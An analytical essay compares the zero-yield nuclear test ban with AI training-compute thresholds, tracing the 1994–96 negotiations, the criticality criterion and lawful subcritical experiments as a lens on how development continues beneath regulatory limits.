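# The zero-yield nuclear test ban, training-compute thresholds, and the development that continues beneath them

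## Test bans, compute thresholds and the problem they share

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) forbids all nuclear explosions, anywhere. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it in September 1996, after a handful of states had set off some 2,000 nuclear devices over half a century. A training-compute threshold is a newer and less settled kind of rule. A company that uses more than a set amount of computation to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes on legal duties or, under some proposals, would break the law.

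Both rules allow a good deal of development to continue. Under the test ban, a state can still experiment on warhead materials and simulate warheads on computers, as the United States and others have continued to do. Under a compute threshold, a developer can still find better algorithms, run small experiments or rework an existing model. Because all of this is lawful, how much a state or company can achieve within the limit is a separate question from whether it cheats.

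### What the test ban forbids

The core of the treaty is Article I, in which each party promises never to set off a "nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", in the text annexed to the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998). Each party must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its control, and must not cause, encourage or take part in one elsewhere. The words "any other" extend the ban to explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) understand the ban as one of "zero yield", which covers any test with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, as Daryl Kimball explained in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

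Before the CTBT, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left states free to test underground. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 then capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT and about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The 1974 treaty most resembles a compute threshold because it set a number and permitted everything below it, which the CTBT does not do.

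Some states had learned a great deal from nuclear testing before the ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016) repeats the Natural Resources Defense Council's totals of 1,030 tests for the United States, 715 for the Soviet Union, 210 for France, and 45 each for Britain and China. The treaty left the records of those tests intact, and a laboratory with records of a thousand explosions has far more data to check a computer model against than one with records of six.

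### Why it is not in force

The treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. These are the states that had nuclear weapons or the potential to build them when diplomats drew up the list. In late 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, including 35 of the 44, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a fact sheet by the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia is the ninth missing state, and the only one that ratified the treaty and then withdrew its ratification.

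The United States stopped testing in 1992 and signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected ratification in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present". No president has brought the treaty to another vote. Russia ratified in June 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023. Moscow said it wanted to put itself on the same footing as Washington and promised not to test as long as the United States also refrained, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's preparatory organisation in Vienna (the CTBTO), told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that despite the revocation, Russia still runs its 32 monitoring facilities and sends their data to Vienna. The last of the 32 was certified in December 2023, a month after the revocation.

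The total of 179 ratifications appears to exclude Russia. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(8) Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2024) gives a total of 177 at the end of 2023 and already lists Russia among the states that had signed but not ratified. Tonga became the 179th ratifying state in July 2026.

According to the CTBTO, the treaty's International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities when complete, which record tremors in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive traces. More than 90 per cent of them already operate, and Floyd says they can detect any explosion on Earth equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

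Because the treaty is not in force, some of its other provisions do not operate yet. The organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site, though some 250 experts rehearsed such an inspection in Namibia in November 2026. Nor can the parties amend the text, because Article VII allows them to propose amendments only after entry into force, and even then a single negative vote defeats a proposal. Article VIII provides for a conference to review the treaty in the light of new science and technology, but only ten years after entry into force. The treaty therefore keeps its 1996 wording, while laboratories have had thirty years to improve what they can do without a nuclear explosion. Drafters of AI rules have reason to notice this, because AI technology changes much faster.

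The ban is also under more strain than at any time since its adoption. In 2026 the United States accused China of a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, and it has made similar accusations against Russia. Both governments deny the accusations. Kimball called the available seismic data on the 2020 event inconclusive and noted that President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis".

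### The parts of a warhead

A modern thermonuclear warhead works in two stages. The primary is a fission bomb, which gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. The pit at its centre is a shell of plutonium or, in some designs, of plutonium and uranium. Chemical explosives around the pit squeeze it until it becomes supercritical, meaning that each generation of neutrons splits more atoms than the one before and the chain reaction grows. Below that point the material is subcritical, and any chain reaction dies out. The secondary is a separate component that holds fusion fuel. Energy from the primary compresses and ignites this fuel. In most designs the secondary supplies most of the yield, the total energy of the explosion.

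If the primary releases too little energy, the secondary may not ignite properly and the weapon fails. The weapons laboratories therefore have a strong interest in exactly how plutonium behaves when explosives crush it. They can study part of that behaviour without a growing chain reaction. By August 2016 the United States had carried out 28 of these "subcritical experiments" in Nevada, which it says do not violate the treaty.

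### Training, inference and compute

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that applies them to an input such as a question. Training sets the weights. A computer passes examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. A training run is this process from start to finish, and for the largest models it uses many thousands of specialised chips at once.

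Developers usually train a model in stages. In pre-training, they adjust the model until it predicts the next fragment of text well across a very large collection of documents. Post-training is all later training, including fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. Inference is the use of the model after training. It doesn't change the weights, but it does use compute, and a developer can often get a better answer by using more, for example by having the model work through a problem at length or make many attempts.

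Compute means processing power, and its usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A training threshold counts the total operations in a run, not the speed of the machine. An American executive order of 2023 required cloud companies to report clusters of chips that could exceed 10^20 operations per second. Running continuously at that speed, a cluster would need 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to reach 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the European Union's AI Act. A slower cluster would reach the same total in a few weeks.

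*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adopts three reasons for limiting compute from earlier writers. Compute is quantifiable, since operations can be counted. It is excludable, because a government can restrict access to advanced chips, as the United States has done with its controls on exports to China since 2022. It is also detectable, because a large run needs a building full of chips that draws a lot of electricity and gives off heat. Outsiders can estimate compute from power use, and infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre. Algorithms and model weights are much harder to limit, because people can carry an algorithm in their heads, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them like any other file.

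A large facility is easier to see from outside than the computing done inside it. Ansari points out that power readings alone are not enough to distinguish an AI training run from a climate simulation, and that no published study has measured the false-alarm rate of a power-based detector. Software that classifies workloads using data from inside the data centre does better. It reached 95 per cent accuracy in one set of trials, but nobody in those trials was trying to disguise the work.

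### An act stands in for a capability

People who draft test bans and compute thresholds worry about capability, meaning how destructive, compact or dependable a warhead can become, or what people could do with a very able AI model. Capability is hard to regulate directly because states and companies keep much of it secret, and two governments could argue for years over whether a warhead had "improved". Acts are much simpler to regulate, since an explosion either took place or did not, and a training run used a definite number of operations. Drafters therefore limit the act and rely on it remaining closely tied to the capability.

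The legal texts show this. According to the CTBT's preamble, the purpose of ending nuclear explosions is "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons", but Article I bans the explosions and does not mention development or improvement. Similarly, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, so it treats compute as evidence of the capability it is concerned with.

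Nuclear tests and training compute can become weaker evidence of capability while the rules based on them stay the same. If physicists can learn from simulations and subcritical experiments what they once learned from a test, the test ban restrains them less, even if they comply with it. If a new method cuts the compute needed for a given ability to a tenth, a run below the limit can legally produce an ability that once required nine times the limit.

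The analogy between nuclear tests and training runs is imperfect because an explosion checks a design, while a training run makes the product itself. Once a state has tested a warhead, it can manufacture hundreds more without another test, and it could even build an untested one and accept the doubt about whether it works. No model exists without some training run, so a limit on runs might constrain developers more than a limit on explosions constrains states. But a developer who already has a strong model can fine-tune it or use its outputs to train another (a technique called distillation), and neither step need involve a run anywhere near the size of the first. In this respect, a company that has a strong model when a limit arrives is in much the same position as the states that had conducted hundreds of explosions before they entered the test ban.

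The two cases also differ greatly in how much evidence they offer. The test ban has a thirty-year record. The world has seen fewer than a dozen nuclear explosions in that time, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea, and the last in 2017. Meanwhile, the larger powers' weapons laboratories have kept working, and outsiders can partly follow their budgets, experiments and warhead programmes. It should therefore be possible to establish at least part of what the laboratories managed to do without testing.

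Training compute is subject to no ban or verification system comparable to those for nuclear tests. The laws that Ansari surveys attach duties to large runs, such as reporting them or assessing their risks, but none forbids a run because of its size. One of them, the American order of 2023, lasted about fifteen months before the next administration revoked it. These laws rely on figures that companies report, and no government has an independent technical means of checking them. International agreements exist only as proposals. One would cap the operations that a chip can perform and keep a register of chips, and another would set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Both would need devices, such as tamper-proof meters inside chips, that nobody has yet built to the standard a treaty would need. Researchers' knowledge of AI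 progress at a given level of compute comes from years in which no law stopped developers from using more.

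## Deciding what counts as a nuclear explosion

The treaty bans nuclear explosions but does not define them. Article I does not specify how much nuclear energy an event must release, or in what way, to count as one. *The CTBT and Zero Yield* (Dorsey, 2010), a talk by a scientist at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, pointed out that the words "zero", "yield" and "threshold" do not appear in the treaty, even though people call it a zero-yield treaty.

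The zero-yield reading of the test ban comes from statements governments made in 1995 and 1996. For the first year and a half of the negotiations, each of the five recognised nuclear powers had tried to keep some kind of nuclear explosion legal.

### What the five powers wanted to keep in 1994

Diplomats began negotiating the treaty in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body in Geneva that decides by consensus. According to Rebecca Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009), the five powers discussed the treaty's scope mostly in private, under the heading "activities not prohibited". Johnson followed the talks from Geneva for a group of British arms-control organisations and later interviewed several of the ambassadors.

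Much of the private argument concerned very small explosions. In a hydronuclear experiment, explosives squeeze a pit that holds just enough plutonium for the chain reaction to start growing, and the nuclear energy released is tiny compared with a weapon's. American laboratories ran such experiments during a testing moratorium between 1958 and 1961 to find out whether some new warheads were "one-point safe", meaning that setting off the explosive at a single spot, as a bullet might, would produce no significant nuclear yield (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Fichtlscherer and von Hippel, *Reducing Tensions Over Nuclear Testing at Very Low Yield*, 2023). They removed plutonium until the pit was certainly safe, then put it back bit by bit, firing the explosive each time at what they thought was its most sensitive point. They stopped when their instruments detected a fission yield or when the design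 had proved safe. The steps were small enough to keep the fission energy below that of one pound of TNT.

In 1994 the Clinton administration wanted a "comprehensive" ban but counted any yield up to 1.8 kilograms (four pounds) of TNT as zero. It took the number from its own safety standard, under which the chance of a larger yield after an accident had to be below one in a million.

Britain and France argued that they had fewer types of warhead than the United States and Russia, so they could not simply retire a doubtful one. They asked for a right to test for safety in "exceptional circumstances". China proposed to ban every weapon test that "releases nuclear energy", without specifying a yield threshold, but to allow nuclear explosions for civilian purposes.

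| State | Yield it wanted to keep legal | Other exemption it sought | When it accepted zero yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg | Easy withdrawal after ten years | 11 August 1995 |
| Britain | About 45 kg | Occasional safety tests | 14 September 1995 |
| Russia | 10 tons | None formally proposed | Formally on 14 May 1996 |
| France | 100 to 300 tons | Occasional safety tests | 10 August 1995 |
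| China | Officially none; perhaps 500 tons if the others insisted on a limit | Peaceful explosions | March 1996, apart from peaceful explosions |

The yields in the table come from Johnson's book and her earlier reporting in ACRONYM's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), so they rest largely on one well-placed observer. The five never presented the figures openly in the Conference. *The comprehensive nuclear test ban*, Arnett's review of the 1994 talks for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, provides some support. Arnett put the French requirement at 200 tonnes and described all five as anxious to keep hydronuclear experiments possible.

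The highest number in the table is more than a quarter of a million times the lowest, and caution was only part of the disagreement. ACRONYM reported that other governments disliked the American figure because they believed American laboratories could learn a lot about weapon design from experiments of only 1.8 kilograms. Russia or China might have needed much larger explosions to learn as much. A single limit would therefore have favoured the state with the best instruments and computers.

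Some non-nuclear states were at first willing to tolerate hydronuclear experiments if the five could agree on a very low limit. The five did not agree, and by mid-1995 that willingness had gone. On 11 May the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, with a test ban promised by 1996. China tested a nuclear device four days later. On 13 June President Jacques Chirac announced that France would resume testing, and the Pentagon was pressing for a treaty that allowed tests of up to 500 tons. By the end of the month the non-aligned states had told the Conference that they opposed testing below any threshold, for any reason.

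### What small tests would have added

Hazel O'Leary, the American energy secretary, had meanwhile asked JASON how useful tests below one kiloton were. JASON is a group of outside scientists, many of them university physicists, who advise the government on technical questions, including secret ones. The fourteen people who wrote its report had unusual authority. The chairman was the Stanford physicist Sidney Drell, and the others included Richard Garwin, who had drawn up the design of the first hydrogen device, and the veteran warhead designers Seymour Sack of Livermore and John Richter of Los Alamos.

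Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, reviewed each type of warhead that the United States planned to keep. They asked whether underground tests at various yields would add significantly to confidence in those warheads over the coming decades. Their answer depended on the size of the test:

- **Up to four pounds.** Hydronuclear tests are possible only after changes that drastically alter how the primary implodes, so they reveal little about small changes in a real warhead. At best they could confirm one-point safety, which the authors thought already well established for American warheads.
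- **Up to 100 tons.** These tests show part of the fission process but give an incomplete and "possibly misleading" picture of performance.
- **About 500 tons.** Modern primaries contain a little deuterium and tritium gas, which fuses when the fission reaction heats it and releases neutrons that split more plutonium. Designers call this boosting. At 500 tons they can watch it begin, and can then estimate with some confidence whether an identical primary would reach full yield.
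- **Above roughly 10 kilotons.** If a serious and unexpected fault appeared, a fix might need tests of this size.

The paper found some value in the 500-ton option. But a few years of such tests would reveal little about a warhead remanufactured decades later, so testing would have to continue indefinitely, which would turn a comprehensive ban into a threshold treaty. The paper ranked the option below surveillance of ageing warheads and below simple measures to make the primaries perform further above the minimum, such as adjusting the boost gas. It considered subcritical experiments with explosives and fissile metal useful and recommended that the treaty permit them.

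Opponents of a ban disputed how to interpret these findings. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power* objected that Drell had supported the opposite conclusion as recently as 1992, and stressed the panel's admission that continued sub-kiloton tests could add to confidence. The Senate debated money for hydronuclear testing and voted to keep the funding. In the Congressional Record (1995) for 5 September, a senator returns to a press report that supporters of the experiments had claimed JASON's backing. The summary offers little support for that claim, since it finds no persuasive case for hydronuclear tests as a way to detect small changes in performance. A few weeks later, Garwin (1995), in *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing*, repeated that sub-kiloton tests contribute much less than close surveillance of the stockpile, and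 hydronuclear tests less still.

Drell and colleagues stated a more important limit on their findings. They assumed that the United States would develop no new warhead designs, and they relied on the results of more than 1,000 American tests, about 150 of them on modern types in the previous twenty years. A country that had done only a handful of tests, or one that wanted a new design, might gain much more from a small explosion. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, physicists at the Natural Resources Defense Council, argued at the time, in the passage that Johnson quotes, that tests of 100 to 200 tons would let designers study fusion and partly check new boosted primaries. JASON therefore showed only that the United States could give up small tests with little loss if it just wanted to maintain the weapons it had.

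### The move to zero

JASON's summary became public on 4 August 1995. By then Chirac's announcement had set off street protests and a boycott of French wine in several countries. On 10 August the French ambassador told the Conference that France now wanted a "truly comprehensive prohibition". Arnett had suggested that France might refuse to sign unless the treaty allowed tests of up to 200 tonnes or France had already finished its test programme. France finished the programme with six explosions between September 1995 and January 1996.

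President Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban" on 11 August. According to ACRONYM, the American figure of 1.8 kilograms could not win agreement, because China would not accept it as a meaning of "zero" and the other three nuclear powers wanted a higher one. The administration could either lower the limit to zero, as the non-nuclear states demanded, or raise it enough for the others to learn something from their tests. After JASON's findings and the public reaction to France, zero looked like the better choice.

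Clinton attached six conditions, which he repeated in his 1997 message to the Senate. They included a well-funded experimental programme to maintain the stockpile, modern weapons laboratories and the ability to resume testing. The United States would also consider leaving the treaty if its officials could no longer vouch for an important type of warhead without testing it.

Britain followed in September. It had no test site of its own and had used the American one in Nevada since 1962, so it had little choice. In October Clinton announced, with Boris Yeltsin beside him, that Yeltsin agreed as well. Russia did not formally confirm this until May 1996, when it listed conditions very like the American ones. China accepted the general wording in late March 1996 and dropped its phrase about the release of nuclear energy, but it still insisted that peaceful explosions be allowed.

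None of this changed the wording of the ban. Australia had proposed the text of Article I in March 1995, and Britain had supported it in April, while the five nuclear-weapon states were still bargaining over how large a hydronuclear experiment to allow. The text was evidently compatible with either a small permitted yield or none. The statements that followed made it a zero-yield ban, though they were worded differently. Britain spoke of a ban on any test explosion "involving any release of nuclear energy, no matter how small", and Russia said the ban would have no thresholds, but neither phrase specifies which experiments are allowed.

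### The line at criticality

The United States uses a physical criterion. According to the State Department, the governments that negotiated the treaty agreed that it bans every explosion that produces a "self-sustaining, supercritical fission chain reaction". This is an American account of what the governments agreed. The five powers made a joint statement about the treaty in 2016, but the sentence that de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues quote from it used the treaty's own undefined words. American officials themselves refer to the "U.S. zero-yield standard" when they accuse Russia of breaching it.

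Whether an experiment counts as a nuclear explosion depends on the multiplication factor, *k*, which is the average number of neutrons in one generation of the chain reaction for each neutron in the generation before. One starting neutron leads, on average, to *k* neutrons in the next generation, *k*² in the one after that, and *kⁿ* after *n* generations.

When *k* is below 1, each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last and the reaction dies out. A single neutron leads to 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons in all, counting itself, which is about 10 when *k* is 0.9 and about 100 when it is 0.99. When *k* is above 1, the number of neutrons grows with each generation. At 1.1, it grows about 14,000-fold in 100 generations, which take about a millionth of a second in a compressed plutonium pit. At 2, about 80 generations are enough to turn one neutron into an explosion of Hiroshima's size. A supercritical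 reaction in a weapon ends only when the metal has blown itself too far apart to sustain it.

The criterion therefore depends on how the reaction behaves, not on how much energy it releases. A laboratory can fire a large number of neutrons into a subcritical assembly and still comply. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues estimate that planned American experiments of this kind will produce about 10 billion fissions and release about 0.3 joules, roughly the energy of a tenth of a milligram of TNT. Clinton's original limit of 1.8 kilograms of TNT would have allowed about 25 million times as much. Just over the line, at a multiplication factor of 1.01, the number of neutrons grows less than threefold in 100 generations. If the assembly flew apart at that point, it might release less energy than a lawful experiment that began with more neutrons.

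Plutonium also gives off energy on its own, through radioactive decay. Dorsey calculated that eight kilograms, roughly the amount inspectors treat as enough for a bomb, produces about 17 watts this way. Within five minutes this adds up to more than the energy of a gram of TNT. Each second, the plutonium gives off more than fifty times as much nuclear energy as the fissions in one of the planned subcritical experiments. Dorsey concluded that "zero yield" is not achievable in nature and that a threshold exists in practice. He is right if "zero" refers to energy. Under the American reading, however, it refers to explosions that produce a supercritical chain reaction, and it is possible to have exactly none of those. The Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* described the rule as "not 1 milligram of yield", meaning yield from nuclear explosions, and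 added that the treaty is less clear about what an explosion is.

Fusion fits the criterion less neatly, because fusion fuel can burn without a fission chain reaction. The American government relied on its 1975 statement that igniting millimetre-sized pellets with lasers or particle beams inside a suitable vessel does not constitute a "nuclear explosive device". In December 2022 a laser shot in California released about three megajoules of fusion energy, equivalent to 0.75 kilograms of TNT. Under the American reading, that shot is lawful but the hydronuclear experiments of 1958 to 1961 are not, even though their yields stayed below one pound (0.45 kilograms).

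The Clinton administration set out what it thought the treaty allowed in the analysis it sent to the Senate in 1997. In the part on *Article I*, it explained that it had decided at the outset not to seek a definition of a nuclear explosion, as this was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. The ban covered "only nuclear explosions, not all activities involving a release of nuclear energy". It then gave examples of permitted work:

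- computer modelling;
- experiments with reactors that run in short bursts, and with machines that deliver very large electrical pulses;
- laser fusion and similar experiments;
- research on the properties of materials, including explosives and fissile metals;
- hydrodynamic experiments, including subcritical ones with fissile material.

The administration described these examples as illustrative, so the list is not exhaustive. It also understood the treaty to allow the design, development, production and alteration of warheads where this was needed to keep the stockpile safe and reliable, provided that there was no nuclear explosion. Preparing for a test was also legal. The treaty thus clearly barred weapons laboratories only from setting off an explosion with a supercritical chain reaction, and it allowed almost everything short of that. Even a brief supercritical reaction remained legal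 in a burst reactor, because the reactor shuts itself down and does not explode.

As a limit, criticality has an advantage over 1.8 kilograms or 500 tons because it comes from physics. Nobody has to defend one number against a slightly higher one, and no state can claim a right to explosions just below the limit. Training compute has no equivalent threshold. Nothing about a training run changes character when it passes 10^25 operations, so drafters have to choose a number and defend it.

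### Banning by purpose instead

Many governments wanted the treaty to stop every method of improving nuclear weapons. Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican diplomat who chaired the talks in 1994, complained that the most advanced countries tended to outlaw a weapon or activity for everyone once they no longer needed it. Indonesia proposed in 1995 to prohibit all nuclear weapon testing, including tests by supercomputer simulation. It withdrew the proposal in February 1996, the same month Iran submitted a complete draft treaty that would have banned all weapon tests, explosive or not.

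India went furthest. It had called for a halt to testing as early as 1954 (Goldblat 1997, *The CTBT*). In October 1995 Atal Behari Vajpayee, soon to be prime minister, told a United Nations committee that using new technology to develop or refine warheads would violate the spirit of a ban. In January 1996 India proposed a preamble stating that the treaty's principal objective was "to end the qualitative improvement and development of nuclear weapon systems". It also wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming within ten years.

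The preamble the negotiators adopted is weaker. It presents the constraint on improving weapons, and an end to the development of "advanced new types", as expected effects of the ban, not as duties of the parties. India did win one addition, a requirement that the review conference also consider whether the treaty is achieving the preamble's aims. The conference still has to wait for the treaty to enter into force.

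India rejected the result as "an unequal treaty" (quoted in ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 1997) and blocked consensus in Geneva. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Johnson doubts that India's objection was wholly sincere. American intelligence had reported apparent test preparations in Rajasthan in late 1995, and India did little to help other non-aligned states strengthen the preamble. It carried out nuclear tests in 1998. But India's argument could be sound even if its motives were selfish, and the American list of permitted activities largely confirms Vajpayee's fears about what the treaty would leave legal. How much the laboratories gained from that freedom has to be judged from the record since 1996.

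The main argument against defining the ban by purpose is that outsiders cannot verify purpose. A computer that models a warhead looks from outside like any other large computer, and a program that engineers use to check whether an old warhead still works can also help them judge a modified one. Inspectors would have to read a state's most closely guarded files and then decide what its scientists intended. In its draft of June 1995, India tried to avoid this problem by describing a physical act. The draft would have banned any release of nuclear energy caused by compressing fissile or fusion material. That wording would have covered subcritical experiments, but also laser fusion, which India wanted to pursue. Australian, British and German diplomats dismissed the draft, and nobody in the Western group took up India's offer to revise it.

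The negotiators met the same difficulty when states asked for exemptions, and in each case they banned the explosions rather than try to judge intentions. Britain and France wanted to allow safety tests, but no one could have checked that a safety test was not also being used to improve a design. The two governments dropped the request in April 1995. China wanted to allow explosions for mining and similar work, although the device used in a peaceful explosion is essentially the same as a bomb. Under a compromise that Canada eventually worked out with China, the treaty bans peaceful explosions, but a review conference may consider allowing them. This would require the agreement of every party at the conference, followed by an amendment to the treaty with no votes against.

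A ban can cover more than explosions without having to judge intentions. Germany and Sweden proposed outlawing direct preparations for a test, and Iran proposed closing the test sites. Both proposals concerned physical activity that outsiders can at least partly observe. The nuclear powers refused. In its analysis of *Article I*, the Clinton administration gave the official reasons, that preparations were too hard to define and too costly to verify, and added that the United States wanted to remain able to resume testing. The United States also opposed closing the sites because they doubled as research laboratories. The difficulty of verification was therefore a real reason for the narrow ban, but it also suited states that did not want a wider one.

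The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which most of the world's non-nuclear states supported at the United Nations in 2017, is worded more broadly than the test ban. Its parties promise never to "develop, test, produce" or possess nuclear weapons, and it uses the word "test" rather than "test explosion". On an ordinary reading, this covers subcritical experiments and simulations carried out for weapons purposes. The treaty does not define "develop" or "test" either, and it has no inspectors to look for weapon research on computers. These gaps matter less because its members have also promised not to have nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already checks that non-nuclear states do not divert uranium or plutonium to bombs. None of the nine states that possess nuclear weapons has joined, so the wider ban does not apply to their laboratories.

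## Experimenting without a nuclear explosion: hydrodynamic and subcritical tests

The American list of permitted work includes two kinds of experiment in which chemical explosives crush metal much as they would in a warhead's primary. Using a real pit with its real explosives would make the plutonium supercritical and cause a nuclear explosion. Hydrodynamic experiments can avoid this by keeping the shape of the device and replacing the plutonium with a metal that cannot sustain a chain reaction. Subcritical experiments use plutonium, but in amounts and arrangements in which any chain reaction dies out.

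### Hydrodynamic experiments and DARHT

"Hydrodynamic" refers to the way solid metal starts to behave like a liquid under enough pressure and shock, as the Government Accountability Office's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) explains. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Energy Department that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories.

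Using a stand-in metal keeps the experiment lawful and makes it easier to carry out, since the explosion does not scatter plutonium over the equipment. The metal must be heavy enough to move roughly as plutonium would. Experimenters can then use a full-scale mock device and watch how the explosive drives the metal inwards.

The main American machine for watching this is the Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility (DARHT) at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Two electron accelerators stand at right angles and point at the spot where the mock device explodes inside a steel vessel. Each fires electrons into a block of heavy metal, which stops them abruptly and gives off a flash of X-rays. The flash passes through the device to a detector behind it, and is so short that the moving metal appears frozen in the image. One accelerator takes a single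 picture and the other takes up to four in quick succession.

These pictures are shadows, and the fraction of the X-rays that gets through the metal is e^(−μm), where *m* is the mass of metal in their path per unit of area and *μ* measures how strongly the metal absorbs them. If a tenth of the X-rays pass through one layer, a hundredth pass through twice as much metal. Physicists can therefore use the brightness of each part of the picture to calculate the mass that the X-rays crossed. They learn where the surfaces of the metal were at that instant, how far the explosive had compressed it and whether it was moving inwards evenly. The second view, from the side, helps them see whether an implosion that looks round from one direction is round.

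Even a sharp radiograph shows only the total mass along each line through the object, so a thin, dense layer can look the same as a thicker, lighter one. To work out the density at each point, physicists have to assume something about the object's shape or compare the image with a computer prediction. The images also capture only a few instants, so physicists must calculate what happened between them.

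The more serious limit is that the experiment uses a stand-in metal, so its images can't show how plutonium melts, resists being squeezed or breaks up at its surface. The experiment also involves no fission. GAO writes that hydrodynamic experiments provide vital data about what happens during a nuclear detonation, but they cover only the stage before nuclear energy begins to matter. A designer can use one to find out that an implosion is lopsided. A well-shaped implosion of the stand-in metal is weaker evidence, because the designer still has to calculate what plutonium would have done.

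### Why the laboratories also use plutonium

Plutonium's behavior is hard to predict. Its crystal structure and density change several times between room temperature and its melting point, and its radioactive decay slowly damages the metal over decades. Chris Frankle, a Los Alamos physicist who coordinates the measurements, calls subcritical experiments "our only source of ground truth on explosively driven plutonium" in an interview for the laboratory's magazine (Gibson 2025, *Answers from underground*). The magazine has an obvious interest in presenting the work as essential, but the physical reasoning is sound, because only an experiment on plutonium can check predictions of how it behaves under these conditions.

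The question has become more pressing because the United States is making pits again. Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, told a House subcommittee that Los Alamos was expanding its capacity in order to produce at least 100 pits by the end of 2028 (Williams 2026, *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*). A new pit may behave differently under shock from an old one, which has had decades to change. NNSS's *Principal Underground Laboratory for Subcritical Experimentation (PULSE)*, a fact sheet from the Nevada test site, gives tracking such changes as the reason for the experiments.

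PULSE is the only place in the United States where laboratories can carry out subcritical experiments with plutonium in quantities comparable to those in weapons. It lies nearly 1,000 feet (300 metres) below the Nevada desert, at the site where the country set off 928 of its nuclear explosions. Until 2024 it was called U1a, after a shaft drilled in 1968 for a nuclear test that was then cancelled. A tunnel later dug from the shaft housed a nuclear test, Ledoux, in 1990. After the United States began a testing moratorium in 1992, an engineer at Los Alamos suggested using the tunnels for subcritical experiments, and the first took place in 1997.

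Each early experiment destroyed the alcove in the tunnel wall where crews fired it. They then filled the alcove with grout, so every experiment needed a new one. Later they fired devices at the bottom of small vertical shafts in the tunnel floor. They now put each device in a steel vessel inside a reusable room, and afterwards seal the vessel, with its plutonium, at the end of a tunnel.

Whether an experiment stays subcritical depends on the amounts of plutonium and explosive and how they are arranged. The laboratory has to make the case in writing before it fires. According to DNFSB's *NNSS Report for February 2026* (2026), each device needs an evaluation that gives further assurance that it will stay subcritical during operations, even if something goes wrong. DNFSB, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, is an independent federal body that checks whether such sites are safe for workers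 and the public. The evaluation is an internal American document, and how outsiders might confirm the result is a separate problem.

During the experiment, one laser system measures how fast the plutonium surface moves, and another tracks its position. Light that bounces off a moving surface changes frequency, and the size of the change gives the speed. Two X-ray machines called Cygnus, installed in 2003 for a single experiment and used ever since, take at least two pictures at different moments. The pictures show how evenly the material implodes and how its density changes, as DARHT's do for stand-in metal.

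### What Nimble and the Los Alamos series set out to measure

On 14 May 2024 the NNSA carried out the first experiment in its Nimble series, as NNSA (2024) announced two days later. Livermore, the California laboratory that shares responsibility for warhead design with Los Alamos, led the work. According to NNSS, the test site, the experiment produced more than 200 channels of data and was the first subcritical experiment to use the Asay window, a new instrument that measures momentum. The declared purpose was to improve the laboratories' computer models of the warheads now in service and those they are modernising.

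NNSS adds that the experiment "performed as predicted" and did not form a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. The second result concerns compliance with the zero-yield standard. The first suggests that the laboratory's models could already predict this experiment fairly well, but outsiders cannot tell how demanding the prediction was because neither it nor the data are public.

In 2023, a Livermore official named the three experiments planned for the Nimble series as Nob Hill, Twin Peaks and Mission Hills, and expected to fire Nob Hill that August, according to Defense Daily's *Livermore’s Next Subcritical Test Coming This Year*. The first experiment in the series took place in May 2024, about nine months later than expected.

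Los Alamos planned a series of five subcritical experiments with plutonium, to begin in early 2026. The series is meant to do more than monitor old warheads. Candace Joggerst, a physicist who designs primaries, told Gibson (2025) in *A critical crew* that the first experiment would test one of her own designs, which she had not been able to do before. Stephen Sintay, who directs the tests, told Gibson that the series would establish a baseline for "how weapons design changes nuclear behavior". The laboratory also planned three preparatory experiments with stand-in materials. Experimenters first test a design's mechanical behaviour with the stand-ins, then use plutonium to check what the stand-ins could not show.

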